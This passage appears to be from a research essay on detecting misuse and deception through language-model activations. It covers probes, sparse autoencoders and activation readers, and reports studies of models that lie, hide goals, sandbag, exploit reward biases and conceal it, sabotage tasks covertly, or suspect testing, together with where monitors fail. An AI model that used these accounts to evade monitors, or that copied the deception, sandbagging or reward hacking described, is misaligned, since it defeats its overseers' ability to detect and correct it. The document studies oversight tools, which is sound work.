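An assessor's detection rate is the share of bad cases it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both. Suppose an assessor with a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% monitors a million interactions, of which one in 10,000 is bad. It flags 95 of the 100 bad interactions, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

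On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad cases, 99% of the same assessor's alarms would be right. Many researchers test on balanced sets, so their results can look far better than those a developer would see in use.

A second check that uses more compute can remove most of the false alarms. For example, a large language model could read the 10,094 flagged interactions in full. If it also has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate, it confirms about 90 of the bad cases and leaves about 100 false alarms. Nearly half of the remaining alarms are then correct, and the second check runs on only 1% of the traffic. However, the system now misses ten bad cases instead of five.

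That calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the probe wrongly flags a security student's question, the language model will probably find it hard to classify too. If the second check wrongly flags 10% of the harmless cases it receives, 1,000 false alarms remain and only 8% of the final alarms are correct.

Many studies report the AUC (or AUROC), which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is useful for comparing probes, but a high AUC can hide poor performance at the low false-positive rates that matter for rare events. Suppose 2% of honest replies score higher than every lie, and the other 98% score lower than every lie. The AUC is 0.98, but a threshold that flags 1% of honest replies catches no lies.

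*AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on the work of AI agents that use tools. A probe for falsification had an AUC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the positive cases with the threshold set for 2% false positives, but only 18.9% at 1%. The agents ran on Gemini, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. The result therefore shows what a reader can extract from the transcripts and is not evidence about Gemini's internal state.

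A false-positive rate also means little without a stated unit, such as a turn or a whole conversation. If a probe wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns, and its errors are independent, a harmless conversation of 100 turns has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. A monitor can score highly by relying on a shortcut. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work in which even an AUC of 0.998 did not establish that a monitor identified malicious content.

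### Judging what users ask for

The evidence is strongest for questions that people can answer by reading the conversation. McKenzie and colleagues trained their high-stakes probes on messages invented by GPT-4o, then tested them on six other collections, including medical notes, mental-health posts and conversations in which a model used software tools. The probes had an average AUC above 0.91. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language model that read the text detected 55%.

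They concluded that neither could work alone where a false alarm affects a user. A probe that only selects conversations for closer review can have a false-positive rate of 20% to 40%, and their probe detected far more at those rates. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so these figures measure agreement with GPT-4o, although people who checked a sample mostly agreed with its labels.

Some of the probe's mistakes suggest that it responded to single words. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not when the researchers removed "emergency". It could also wrongly rate prompts in favour of "responsible money laundering" as low-stakes. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples similar to the data it would be used on improved the probe markedly, and with more examples it outperformed the best text monitor that worked from a prompt alone.

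Kramár and colleagues compared their probes for cyberattack requests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to classify the same requests. The table shows the probe they selected for further experiments.

| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text |
|---|---|---|
| Flags an ordinary coding request | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags a harmless security question | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses a short attack request | 8.6% | 8.6% |
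| Misses an attack in a very long prompt | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses an attack spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses an attack that uses a known jailbreak | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Misses an attack disguised as a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error over all tests | 2.6% | 2.0% |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards. The probe was about as good as Flash overall and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, but it would wrongly flag about 7,000 out of a million ordinary coding requests. Kramár and colleagues got their lowest error by accepting the probe's answer when its score was very high or very low and using Flash for the remaining 8% of cases. The margins of error were wide, so the ranking of the best systems is uncertain.

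The largest study so far, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026), trained a probe on Reflection AI's model Beam using more than a million labelled passages from long sessions with AI agents. Each request, action or explanation had its own label, whereas most earlier misuse probes learned from one label for a whole turn or conversation. The probe could therefore learn to flag a harmful request without also flagging the refusal that followed.

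The researchers set every detector's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the harmless sessions in their validation data. On new sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of the harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a large language model reading the text, detected 72.7%. They also replayed successful attacks on Beam from an automated attacker. The share of all attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had never received feedback from the probe, so this doesn't show how well the probe would detect attacks designed to evade it.

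The text monitors did better on harmless coding work and on single requests. In 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source, the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%. On single requests, at a stricter threshold, the probe detected 67.6% of harmful requests and flagged 2% of harmless ones. Kimi K3 detected 57.6% and flagged 0.13%.

If one request in 10,000 were harmful, about 4% of Kimi K3's alarms would be right, compared with 0.3% of the probe's. Having so many fewer false alarms would be well worth the lower detection rate. But the test included only 750 harmless requests, so Kimi K3's false alarm rate of 0.13% comes from a single false alarm and could easily be several times higher in use.

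### Do the activations help, or only the training?

Kimi K3 made one quick judgement per passage using a written policy, whereas the probe was trained on a million examples labelled by the same elaborate process as the test data. Some of the probe's 20-point lead in the long sessions must come from that training, and a text monitor with the same training might have done as well.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made a fairer comparison at Anthropic. They wanted to stop people from using jailbreaks to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained a linear probe on all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4, and used largely the same examples to train a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as a text classifier. They set both thresholds to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. The probe let through about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 jailbreak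 attempts by people whose work neither classifier had trained on. This almost matched Haiku, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

A well-trained text classifier can be about as accurate as a probe, and the clearest advantage of using activations is that it takes less computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a linear probe on all the layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes need about a million times less computation than their larger text monitors.

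The probe still adds some delay. When Alfano and colleagues ran it on the same chips as Beam with 64 users at once, Beam's output slowed by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own chip cut the slowdown to 0.6% but required five chips instead of four.

Activations also add some information. In the Anthropic experiments, the probe and the text classifier made less similar mistakes than two text classifiers did, and averaging the scores of the probe and Haiku worked better than using either alone. McKenzie and colleagues also found that combining their probe with text monitors worked better than using either alone, even though each monitor was weaker than the probe. This makes the earlier calculation for two checks more realistic, since a second check helps most when its mistakes differ from the first's.

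Another way to combine asking and probing is to put a question to the observed model and read its activations as it prepares to answer. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, call this "prompted probing". According to the OpenAI team's summary, it beat both asking the model and ordinary probing. Each question requires extra computation, so prompted probing loses some of the efficiency of ordinary probing.

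### What developers run in production

Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed Google DeepMind's deployment of probes against cyberattacks in public versions of Gemini. Their published experiments cover probes only on users' prompts and leave the model's replies for future work.

Anthropic's two-stage system runs a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout every exchange. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a version of Haiku 4.5 trained as a classifier reads the exchange, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block it. In an earlier post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reported that a linear probe could perform as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the observed model, and that probes worked well as a first stage.

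Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in a shadow deployment for a month from 1 December 2025, scoring real traffic without acting on the results. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for blocking. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been real attempts to misuse Claude, so the 0.05% is not a false-positive rate. The system needed about one-fortieth of the computation of a single text classifier that read everything.

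People paid to attack the system made about 198,000 attempts over roughly 1,700 hours. They found one serious weakness, but no single method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. This is better evidence than results on a fixed test set, because the attackers could adapt to the system.

OpenAI has also published a probe design, which Alfano and colleagues list alongside Google's and Anthropic's. All three are for detecting users who misuse the model. OpenAI has another reason to be interested in probes, because its GPT-6 Astra reveals less in its written reasoning than earlier models did. *astra is hard to monitor*, a post from September 2026, quotes the company as saying it is investigating alternatives, including activation-based methods.

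### Lies and hidden goals

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues introduced the best-known deception probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained it on Llama-3.3-70B with pairs of prompts that told the model to be honest or deceptive, and reported that it detected at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-positive rate. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work at AISI and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

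The signal seems to be real. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) also reproduced the probe on the same model. It is less clear what the signal represents. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined eight earlier probes and pointed out that developers present some of them as deception detectors, although they are in effect trained for the narrower task of detecting lies.

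*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on a wider range of lies, including some from models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues report that two main types of detector, including probes like Goldowsky-Dill's, performed close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings. But they doubted that all the models in such tests were really lying, since some might believe their false answers or give them by reflex.

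The researchers therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning revealed their beliefs. One had learned that its user was a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasoned that the user was female and wrote "je suis allée", the feminine form. When asked directly whether the user was male or female, it reasoned that it knew but should deny knowing, and then did so. The researchers kept only replies where the reasoning showed the belief.

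The table gives the median balanced accuracy for three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of honest replies that a detector doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy on instructed lies | Balanced accuracy on trained-in lies | AUC on trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe modelled on Goldowsky-Dill's | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
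| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using its answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The probe in the top row still ranked lies above honest replies 75% of the time, but its balanced accuracy was barely better than guessing. This suggests that the threshold the researchers had set on ordinary conversations was in the wrong place. A better threshold would recover some of the loss, but finding it would require verified lies, which are scarce. This probe also did badly when the researchers only instructed a model to hide the user's gender, so it had trouble with that kind of lie even without training. The "did you lie?" probe handled the instructed version well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so the training probably did weaken that probe.

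A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained-in lies, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had selected lies that could be detected from the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors might help as one tool among several, but can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) found an even sharper contrast on two Llama models. Its detectors separated instructed lies from truthful replies with AUCs of 0.90 to 1.00, but the AUCs were 0.53 to 0.72 for lies the models told without an added instruction. One would expect this gap if the detectors had partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie.

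### A larger deception dataset

The strongest results come from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues in *Telling FIBS*, published by the research group FAR.AI in October 2026. They avoided the problem of intent by looking for knowing falsehoods, meaning statements the model believes to be false. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, many of them existing conversations with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply added at the end. Anyone can label such a reply by reading the conversation. They also used larger probes, including a small network, similar to a language model, that reads six layers and many tokens at once.

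Researchers first tested the probes on AI agents told to carry out a secret side task while doing an ordinary job. After each step, they inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". The best probe had an AUC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best text monitor. The gap was wider at a 1% false-positive rate. The best probe on a large Qwen model then flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than Kimi K3 did, by 25 to 28 percentage points.

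The comparison favours the probes in some ways. The text monitors had no access to the agent's system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start) or its reasoning, whereas the system prompt can affect the activations that a probe reads. Some of the strongest commercial models also refused many monitoring requests, which lowered their scores. But a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the secret instruction, because steps taken before the sabotage began counted as honest. The results are good evidence that probes can detect sabotage that an agent has been told to commit, but weaker evidence about sabotage that it decides on for itself.

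Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested cases that nobody can judge from the text alone, in which two models deny having the same secret goal in the same way but only one has it. Their probes distinguished true denials from false ones with AUCs of 0.90 to 0.997 for five of eight models, and 0.81 and 0.83 for two more. The AUC was 0.63 for the eighth, which had learned to do badly at mathematics on purpose. The researchers argue that this model may not have believed it had the goal, and the AUC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour.

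Seven of the eight models came from Cooney and colleagues, whose own probes had done much worse, so more data and larger probes probably help. But the researchers also tried the far simpler method of asking each model whether it had responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". The median AUC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe, so on these models the probe added little to what their output probabilities already showed.

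The test closest to ordinary use involved models developed in China, which no experimenter had trained to lie but which often make false statements about politically sensitive subjects. For all but the smallest model, every probe design separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUC of at least 0.98. However, the test left out answers that were not clearly truthful or deceptive, and a probe could have done well partly by recognising the style of official statements.

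A probe could miss a goal that a model has only some of the time. The researchers trained one of the hidden-goal models to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to behave normally with free users. At a 2% false-positive rate, the probe caught 94% of the model's denials that it had this goal when it was talking to business customers, but only 2% of the same denials to free users, so someone who tested it only in its role with free users would find nothing. The researchers suggest that the model may "believe" it has no such goal when it talks to free users.

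Deception probes seem to improve as models become more capable. Across 31 models, Cooney and colleagues found that all four of their detectors tended to do better on instructed lies from more capable models. The FIBS probes did far worse on the smallest model in each family, and were still improving when the researchers ran out of training data. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that a good spam probe often needed fewer positive examples on larger models. Nobody has shown that the trend holds for lies a model tells without being instructed to.

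### Does partial understanding make better detectors?

Detection might work better once people understand something about a network's parts, and sparse autoencoders offer a way to test this. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands or even a million. People can often describe what a feature responds to, such as mentions of living rooms, so a probe trained on features rather than raw activations might be less likely to learn an accidental pattern.

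Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. For each question, they picked the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples and trained a linear probe on them. They then simulated a developer choosing the best of a set of ordinary methods on validation data, and measured whether adding the feature-based probes to the set improved the final result.

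Letting the developer also choose feature-based probes made the average result slightly worse. The developer chose one for 14 of the 113 questions, but the gains didn't carry over to the test data. The researchers expected features to help more when data were poor, so they repeated the comparison with as few as two training examples, with very unequal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, and with up to half of the training labels corrupted. Features gave no consistent advantage in any of these cases. Ordinary probes also did better when the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance when they were in another language.

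The descriptions did have some use. In one language test, a probe for the phrase "living room" relied on eight features, including one for objects related to scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature for living rooms raised the AUC by 0.024. *GateWatch* (2026) reported an accuracy of 95.5% for a new kind of compact probe, compared with 89.4% for one based on a sparse autoencoder. Its design is also meant to be easy to interpret, so a probe can be readable without using sparse autoencoder features.

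These results count against the view that people must understand a network before they can usefully detect anything in it. Google and Anthropic built useful misuse detectors without explaining how their models represent an attack, and the partial understanding that sparse autoencoders offer has not improved on ordinary probes. But people can describe a feature while knowing little about what the network does with it, so these experiments don't test whether a full account of the mechanism would help. Kantamneni and colleagues also had reliable test labels for every question. Such labels are scarce for a model's own intentions, where understanding how the model produces a lie could still reveal things that a probe trained on examples would miss.

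## Can an assessor answer questions that were not fixed in advance?

Ersatz interpretability, as Byrnes defines it, lets developers answer only a finite list of questions that they chose before training. An assessor for deception outputs one number, which may rise because the AI is planning to deceive its user, worrying that the user is deceiving it, remembering a famous fraud or reading a spy novel. Only the first of these warrants an alarm, and developers couldn't single it out even with a separate assessor for every word in the dictionary.

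In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes two things that people might want to find inside an AI: its concepts, such as *kill* and *humans*, and its propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, and an attitude is the system's stance towards it, such as belief, desire, intention or supposition. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition still doesn't reveal the attitude, since a system that represents the outbreak of a war may believe that one has started or may be trying to start it.

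Many philosophers doubt that AI systems have beliefs or desires. Chalmers avoids that dispute by using looser notions of both that don't require a mind. For example, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal, and that is enough to explain what it does.

### Keeping a log of thoughts

Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a system that would take the facts about an AI's computation and list the AI's attitudes over time. His sample log for a chess program contains the goal of winning, a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. An ideal log would also show which earlier attitudes led to which later ones, and which internal mechanisms were responsible. He expects the work to take decades.

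No log could be complete, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, along with endless other statements of that form. Chalmers suggests logging only active thoughts, or only the most important ones. In a neural network, active thoughts would be in the activations and inactive beliefs in the weights, so an assessor that reads activations could cover only the active thoughts.

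Some probes already detect propositions. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained a probe to tell from its activations whether square e4 held a black tile. When they altered the activations so that the probe detected a white tile instead, the network chose moves that fit a board with a white tile on that square. Chalmers considers this fairly strong evidence that the network represents the board.

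He still finds probes a poor basis for a thought log. Each proposition needs its own probe, so the log would miss any thought that nobody had anticipated. Training a probe also requires someone to know whether the proposition is true, which is easy in Othello but hard almost everywhere else. Researchers can use facts about the world to train a probe for something like belief, but there is no obvious way to train one for goals without independent information about what the goals are.

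Feng and colleagues (2024) made probes more flexible by building propositions out of parts. One probe finds names, another finds countries, and a third matches each name to a country, giving results such as "Greg lives in Italy". With 100 names and 50 countries, these three probes could cover 5,000 propositions. But someone still had to decide in advance to look for people and where they live.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need questions fixed in advance, because it finds its features without labels. Chalmers describes one with 34 million features, of which about 100 were active at a time, and suggests logging the active ones at every token. The log would mostly list concepts, though, and some entries would be ambiguous. For example, a "sycophancy" feature might be active because the model is flattering someone, even if it isn't thinking about flattery.

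A model's written reasoning comes closest to a thought log, since it consists of sentences and often states goals, but it can be false and it leaves things out. Training a model to report its internal states accurately would solve that, but Chalmers points out that this is the thought-logging problem again.

### Putting questions to an activation reader

Activation readers are an attempt to produce such reports. A language model normally begins by turning each token of its prompt into a vector. To use the model as an activation reader, researchers write a prompt containing a placeholder token, then replace the placeholder's vector with an activation from the observed system, usually after rescaling it. The reader processes this vector with the rest of the prompt, which may include a question, and writes its answer one token at a time.

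Ordinary language models can do this a little without training, but they have never met an activation in that position. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced a way to train them in 2024, called LatentQA. Barez and colleagues describe the steps. A commercial language model first writes a "control prompt" that gives the observed model some goal, persona or other attribute, together with a question about that attribute and the right answer. The observed model then processes the control prompt, and the researchers save an activation *h*. Finally they train the activation reader on many sets of activation, question *q* and answer *a*, using the standard loss for language models:

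*L* = −Σₜ log *p*(*a*ₜ | *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *q*, *h*)

Here *a*ₜ is token *t* of the right answer. If the answer has two tokens and the activation reader gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the loss is about 0.69 + 0.22 = 0.91. Training lowers the loss by making the right answer more probable.

In one training example, a user asks for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics in the next reply, and the assistant agrees. The activation reader must then answer how the assistant engages the user. The researchers know that the right answer mentions paradoxes and quantum mechanics because the user asked for them. Like a deception probe trained on instructed lies, the activation reader learns from thoughts that somebody told the model to have, but has to generalise to thoughts that the model came up with itself. Barez and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem with the method.

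*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen et al., 2025) tried to improve generalisation by training on more varied tasks. Developers had mostly trained earlier activation readers for one task, such as describing what a model believed about its user, and tested them on similar cases. Karvonen and colleagues instead tested their readers, called oracles, on tasks very different from the training data, where they could compare the results with other methods. The usual training mixture for oracles now includes the LatentQA conversations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and an exercise on web text in which the oracle predicts the words before or after an activation. The exercise needs no human labels, and this kind of practice makes the oracles better at answering questions.

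It may also teach them a shortcut. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle can reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text. Suppose a user's message contains small grammatical slips. The oracle might reconstruct the message, infer from the slips that the user is a foreigner, and report this as the model's thought, even though the model never considered the question. The blueberry detector could go wrong in the same way.

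The paper's proposed remedies include better training conversations, text that the observed model wrote, stronger insertion of the activations, and activations from several layers and tokens at once. According to the paper, these would probably help only partly, and the largest gains would probably come from a better exercise that needs no labels, which nobody has yet found.

The wording of a question also affects the answer. For *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings could move the scores by 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a reply concerning electronic locks, it confidently made up a story about memorable brand names. Others, after millions of examples of the text exercise, sometimes tried to reproduce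 the preceding words instead of answering the question. The training was minimal, and better training should improve the results, but any question gives an oracle something to build a plausible answer around, such as an easy guess of "yes" when asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian.

### From activations to words and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' main proposal, the natural language autoencoder, needs no questions. It consists of two language models, both made from copies of the observed system. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation *h* and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces *ĥ*, an estimate of the original activation. Training is meant to reduce the average squared distance between the two, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².

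The reconstructor learns by ordinary supervised learning, since the right output is known. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that led to the closest reconstructions. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

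where *h̄* is the average activation. For example, if activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from *h̄*, and reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Always guessing the average would score 0. Anthropic's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The method doesn't need anyone to supply the right description, because the activation provides the correction during training, much as the wall did for the Horde robot's predictions. The method can therefore use activations whose meaning no person knows. This is an advantage over LatentQA, which can only learn from cases where somebody knows the answer.

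The method still isn't entirely free of human-style labels. Without preparation, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. So the researchers first had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read snippets of text and describe what a language model "must be thinking about" at the end of each one. Before starting reinforcement learning, they trained the verbaliser and reconstructor on these descriptions, which brought the FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4. The verbaliser therefore begins by imitating another model's guesses about thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases, which they didn't study carefully.

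The descriptions can reveal things that nobody would have thought to ask about. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message written in English. In one such conversation, Russian kept appearing in the descriptions long before the reply, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian reply. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language. They searched for such examples and found them.

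Another case concerns the difference between a concept and an attitude. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 to work out a sum whose answer was 491, and rigged its calculator to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where Opus gave the answer, not before it. The researchers concluded that Opus had registered the mismatch and had not been planning to deceive anyone. A deception probe that averaged its scores over the reply could have given the same number whether Opus was planning to deceive or had only registered the mismatch. However, the researchers had to infer the attitude from where the references to deception appeared, because the verbaliser didn't identify it.

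### Why good reconstruction does not make the words true

The training rewards descriptions that the reconstructor can use, whether or not they are true. In the extreme case, the two models could develop a private code in which "umbrella" stands for contract law. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their order and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the information seems to be in the meaning of the descriptions and not in a pattern of the wording.

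That check can't detect a consistent mistake. Suppose the verbaliser writes "the model suspects a test" whenever a prompt is laid out like an exam, whether or not the model suspects anything. The reconstructor would learn which activations go with that phrase and reproduce them well, and it would do just as well if the phrase were translated into French.

Descriptions also contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. A false detail like this does little harm to the reconstruction, because it still points the reconstructor towards Korean history. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

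The researchers tried three ways of telling true statements from false ones:

- Deleting a true statement usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to judge a single statement.
- General themes were right more often than specific details such as names and quotations.
- A statement that also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true.

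These rules come from statements about the input text, which anyone can check by reading the text. Nobody knows how well the rules work for statements about what the model was thinking, which are the ones that matter for deception. A consistent mistake would also pass the third test, because it would recur from token to token.

### Does the account come from the activation?

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, describe a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. This happened because the statistics didn't correct for the number of places the researchers had looked. Méloux and colleagues say many interpretability methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, can likewise produce plausible explanations of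 networks whose connections are still random. They want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives.

A fluent verbaliser needs this kind of test more than a linear probe does, because it can draw on everything a language model knows. One test is to change the description and see whether the observed model's behaviour changes to match. When Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the descriptions suggested that it planned to end the second with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description to be about a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to Opus's own activations at the end of the first line. When the addition was large enough, Opus stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended with "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some of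 the verses were garbled.

That result might mean only that adding the idea of a mouse makes a model write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus for an odd number, but its system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty, Opus gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than that of a random change of the same kind. They didn't mention odd numbers in the edit, so the description probably captured something Opus was using to choose. The setting is fragile, though, and the original behaviour didn't seem to occur in the public version of Opus.

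The researchers had no right answers for whether Opus suspected it was being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each reply and counted the reply as suspicious if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions counted as suspicious, and both were about designing tests. More than 5% of replies counted as suspicious on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Opus never wrote down any suspicion. Rewriting the prompts to seem more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations where the researchers tried it.

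A verbaliser that only recognised exam-like prompts would give much the same results, since realistic prompts look less like exams. That explanation fits less well with a further experiment, in which the researchers kept the prompts the same but pushed Opus's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being told about a test. The rate rose and fell as expected on all six evaluations. The researchers claim only that the measure moves in the right direction. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that Opus thinks a test is 20% likely, and on one evaluation the measure found less suspicion than Opus had written down, probably because the 50 tokens didn't include the relevant sentence.

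The verbaliser's own knowledge matters most in the strongest practical result. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in the systems that score AI replies during training. They then taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to find the cause of this behaviour. With a verbaliser, the agent could succeed without seeing any of the training data, whereas sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help.

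However, the verbaliser had started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so it had also learned about the invented study. When it mentioned the study, the information could have come from its own weights rather than the activation. There is some evidence that the activations contributed. Verbalisers trained on a later layer named particular biases but not the idea that ties them together, although their training was otherwise similar, so what they said depended at least partly on the activations. For an investigator who wants leads, the origin of a lead matters little as long as somebody can confirm it. It matters more for a monitor, which has to report what the model is thinking at that moment.

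These autoencoders also need a lot of compute, which makes them better suited to investigation. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing each token of a 1,000-token reply takes half a million tokens, whereas a linear probe needs one weighted sum per token. A verbaliser may also be unable to put some thoughts into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention hidden triggers, which make a model misbehave when a certain phrase appears in its input. A model may be unable to describe its own trigger even though other methods can detect it.

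### Giving up on full explanation

Activation readers don't need the fixed list in Byrnes's definition, but they are still ersatz interpretability. Nobody can say which part of an activation led a verbaliser to write a given sentence, so anyone who uses one relies on a second network that they don't understand either.

Anthropic seems willing to accept this for now. Its interpretability team spent years trying to break networks into understandable parts and explain how they work together. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses mainly on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems this way, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Another reason is that AI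 systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were thinking at the time. Lindsey reports that a complete account of the mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is going well enough that Anthropic already runs monitors based on it. The team doesn't yet consider these monitors reliable enough to be the main defence.

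Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team has moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it can solve directly, and that it judges progress by experiments.

This approach risks producing neither understanding nor the best safety tools. Work on activations is expensive, and if it is judged only by its scores on safety tasks, it has to compete with cheaper methods that just read the text. Projects that explain something about a network but don't beat a text monitor will tend to lose support. Activation readers could then fail by both standards, because they don't explain the network and may describe thoughts that aren't there. The audit of Haiku is a partial answer, since the verbaliser helped an agent do something it otherwise couldn't do reliably. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that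 a language model with the full text would probably do well on all the tests they used to track the verbaliser's progress.

The retreat may also have come too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argues that the field misread its evidence. Researchers had found neurons that responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that networks pack concepts together almost arbitrarily. In the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, hardly any neurons made sense. Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the design, without changing the model's size or training data, make 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, and that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters.

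Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, the basic parts of a network are much easier to understand than most researchers feared, but someone would still have to work out how millions of them combine to produce a lie. Byrnes doubted that people would ever have time for that much study. Cammarata's answer is to run the experiments "at agentic scale", which would leave much of the work to AI agents.

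## Do the labels stay correct as the system learns and meets new situations?

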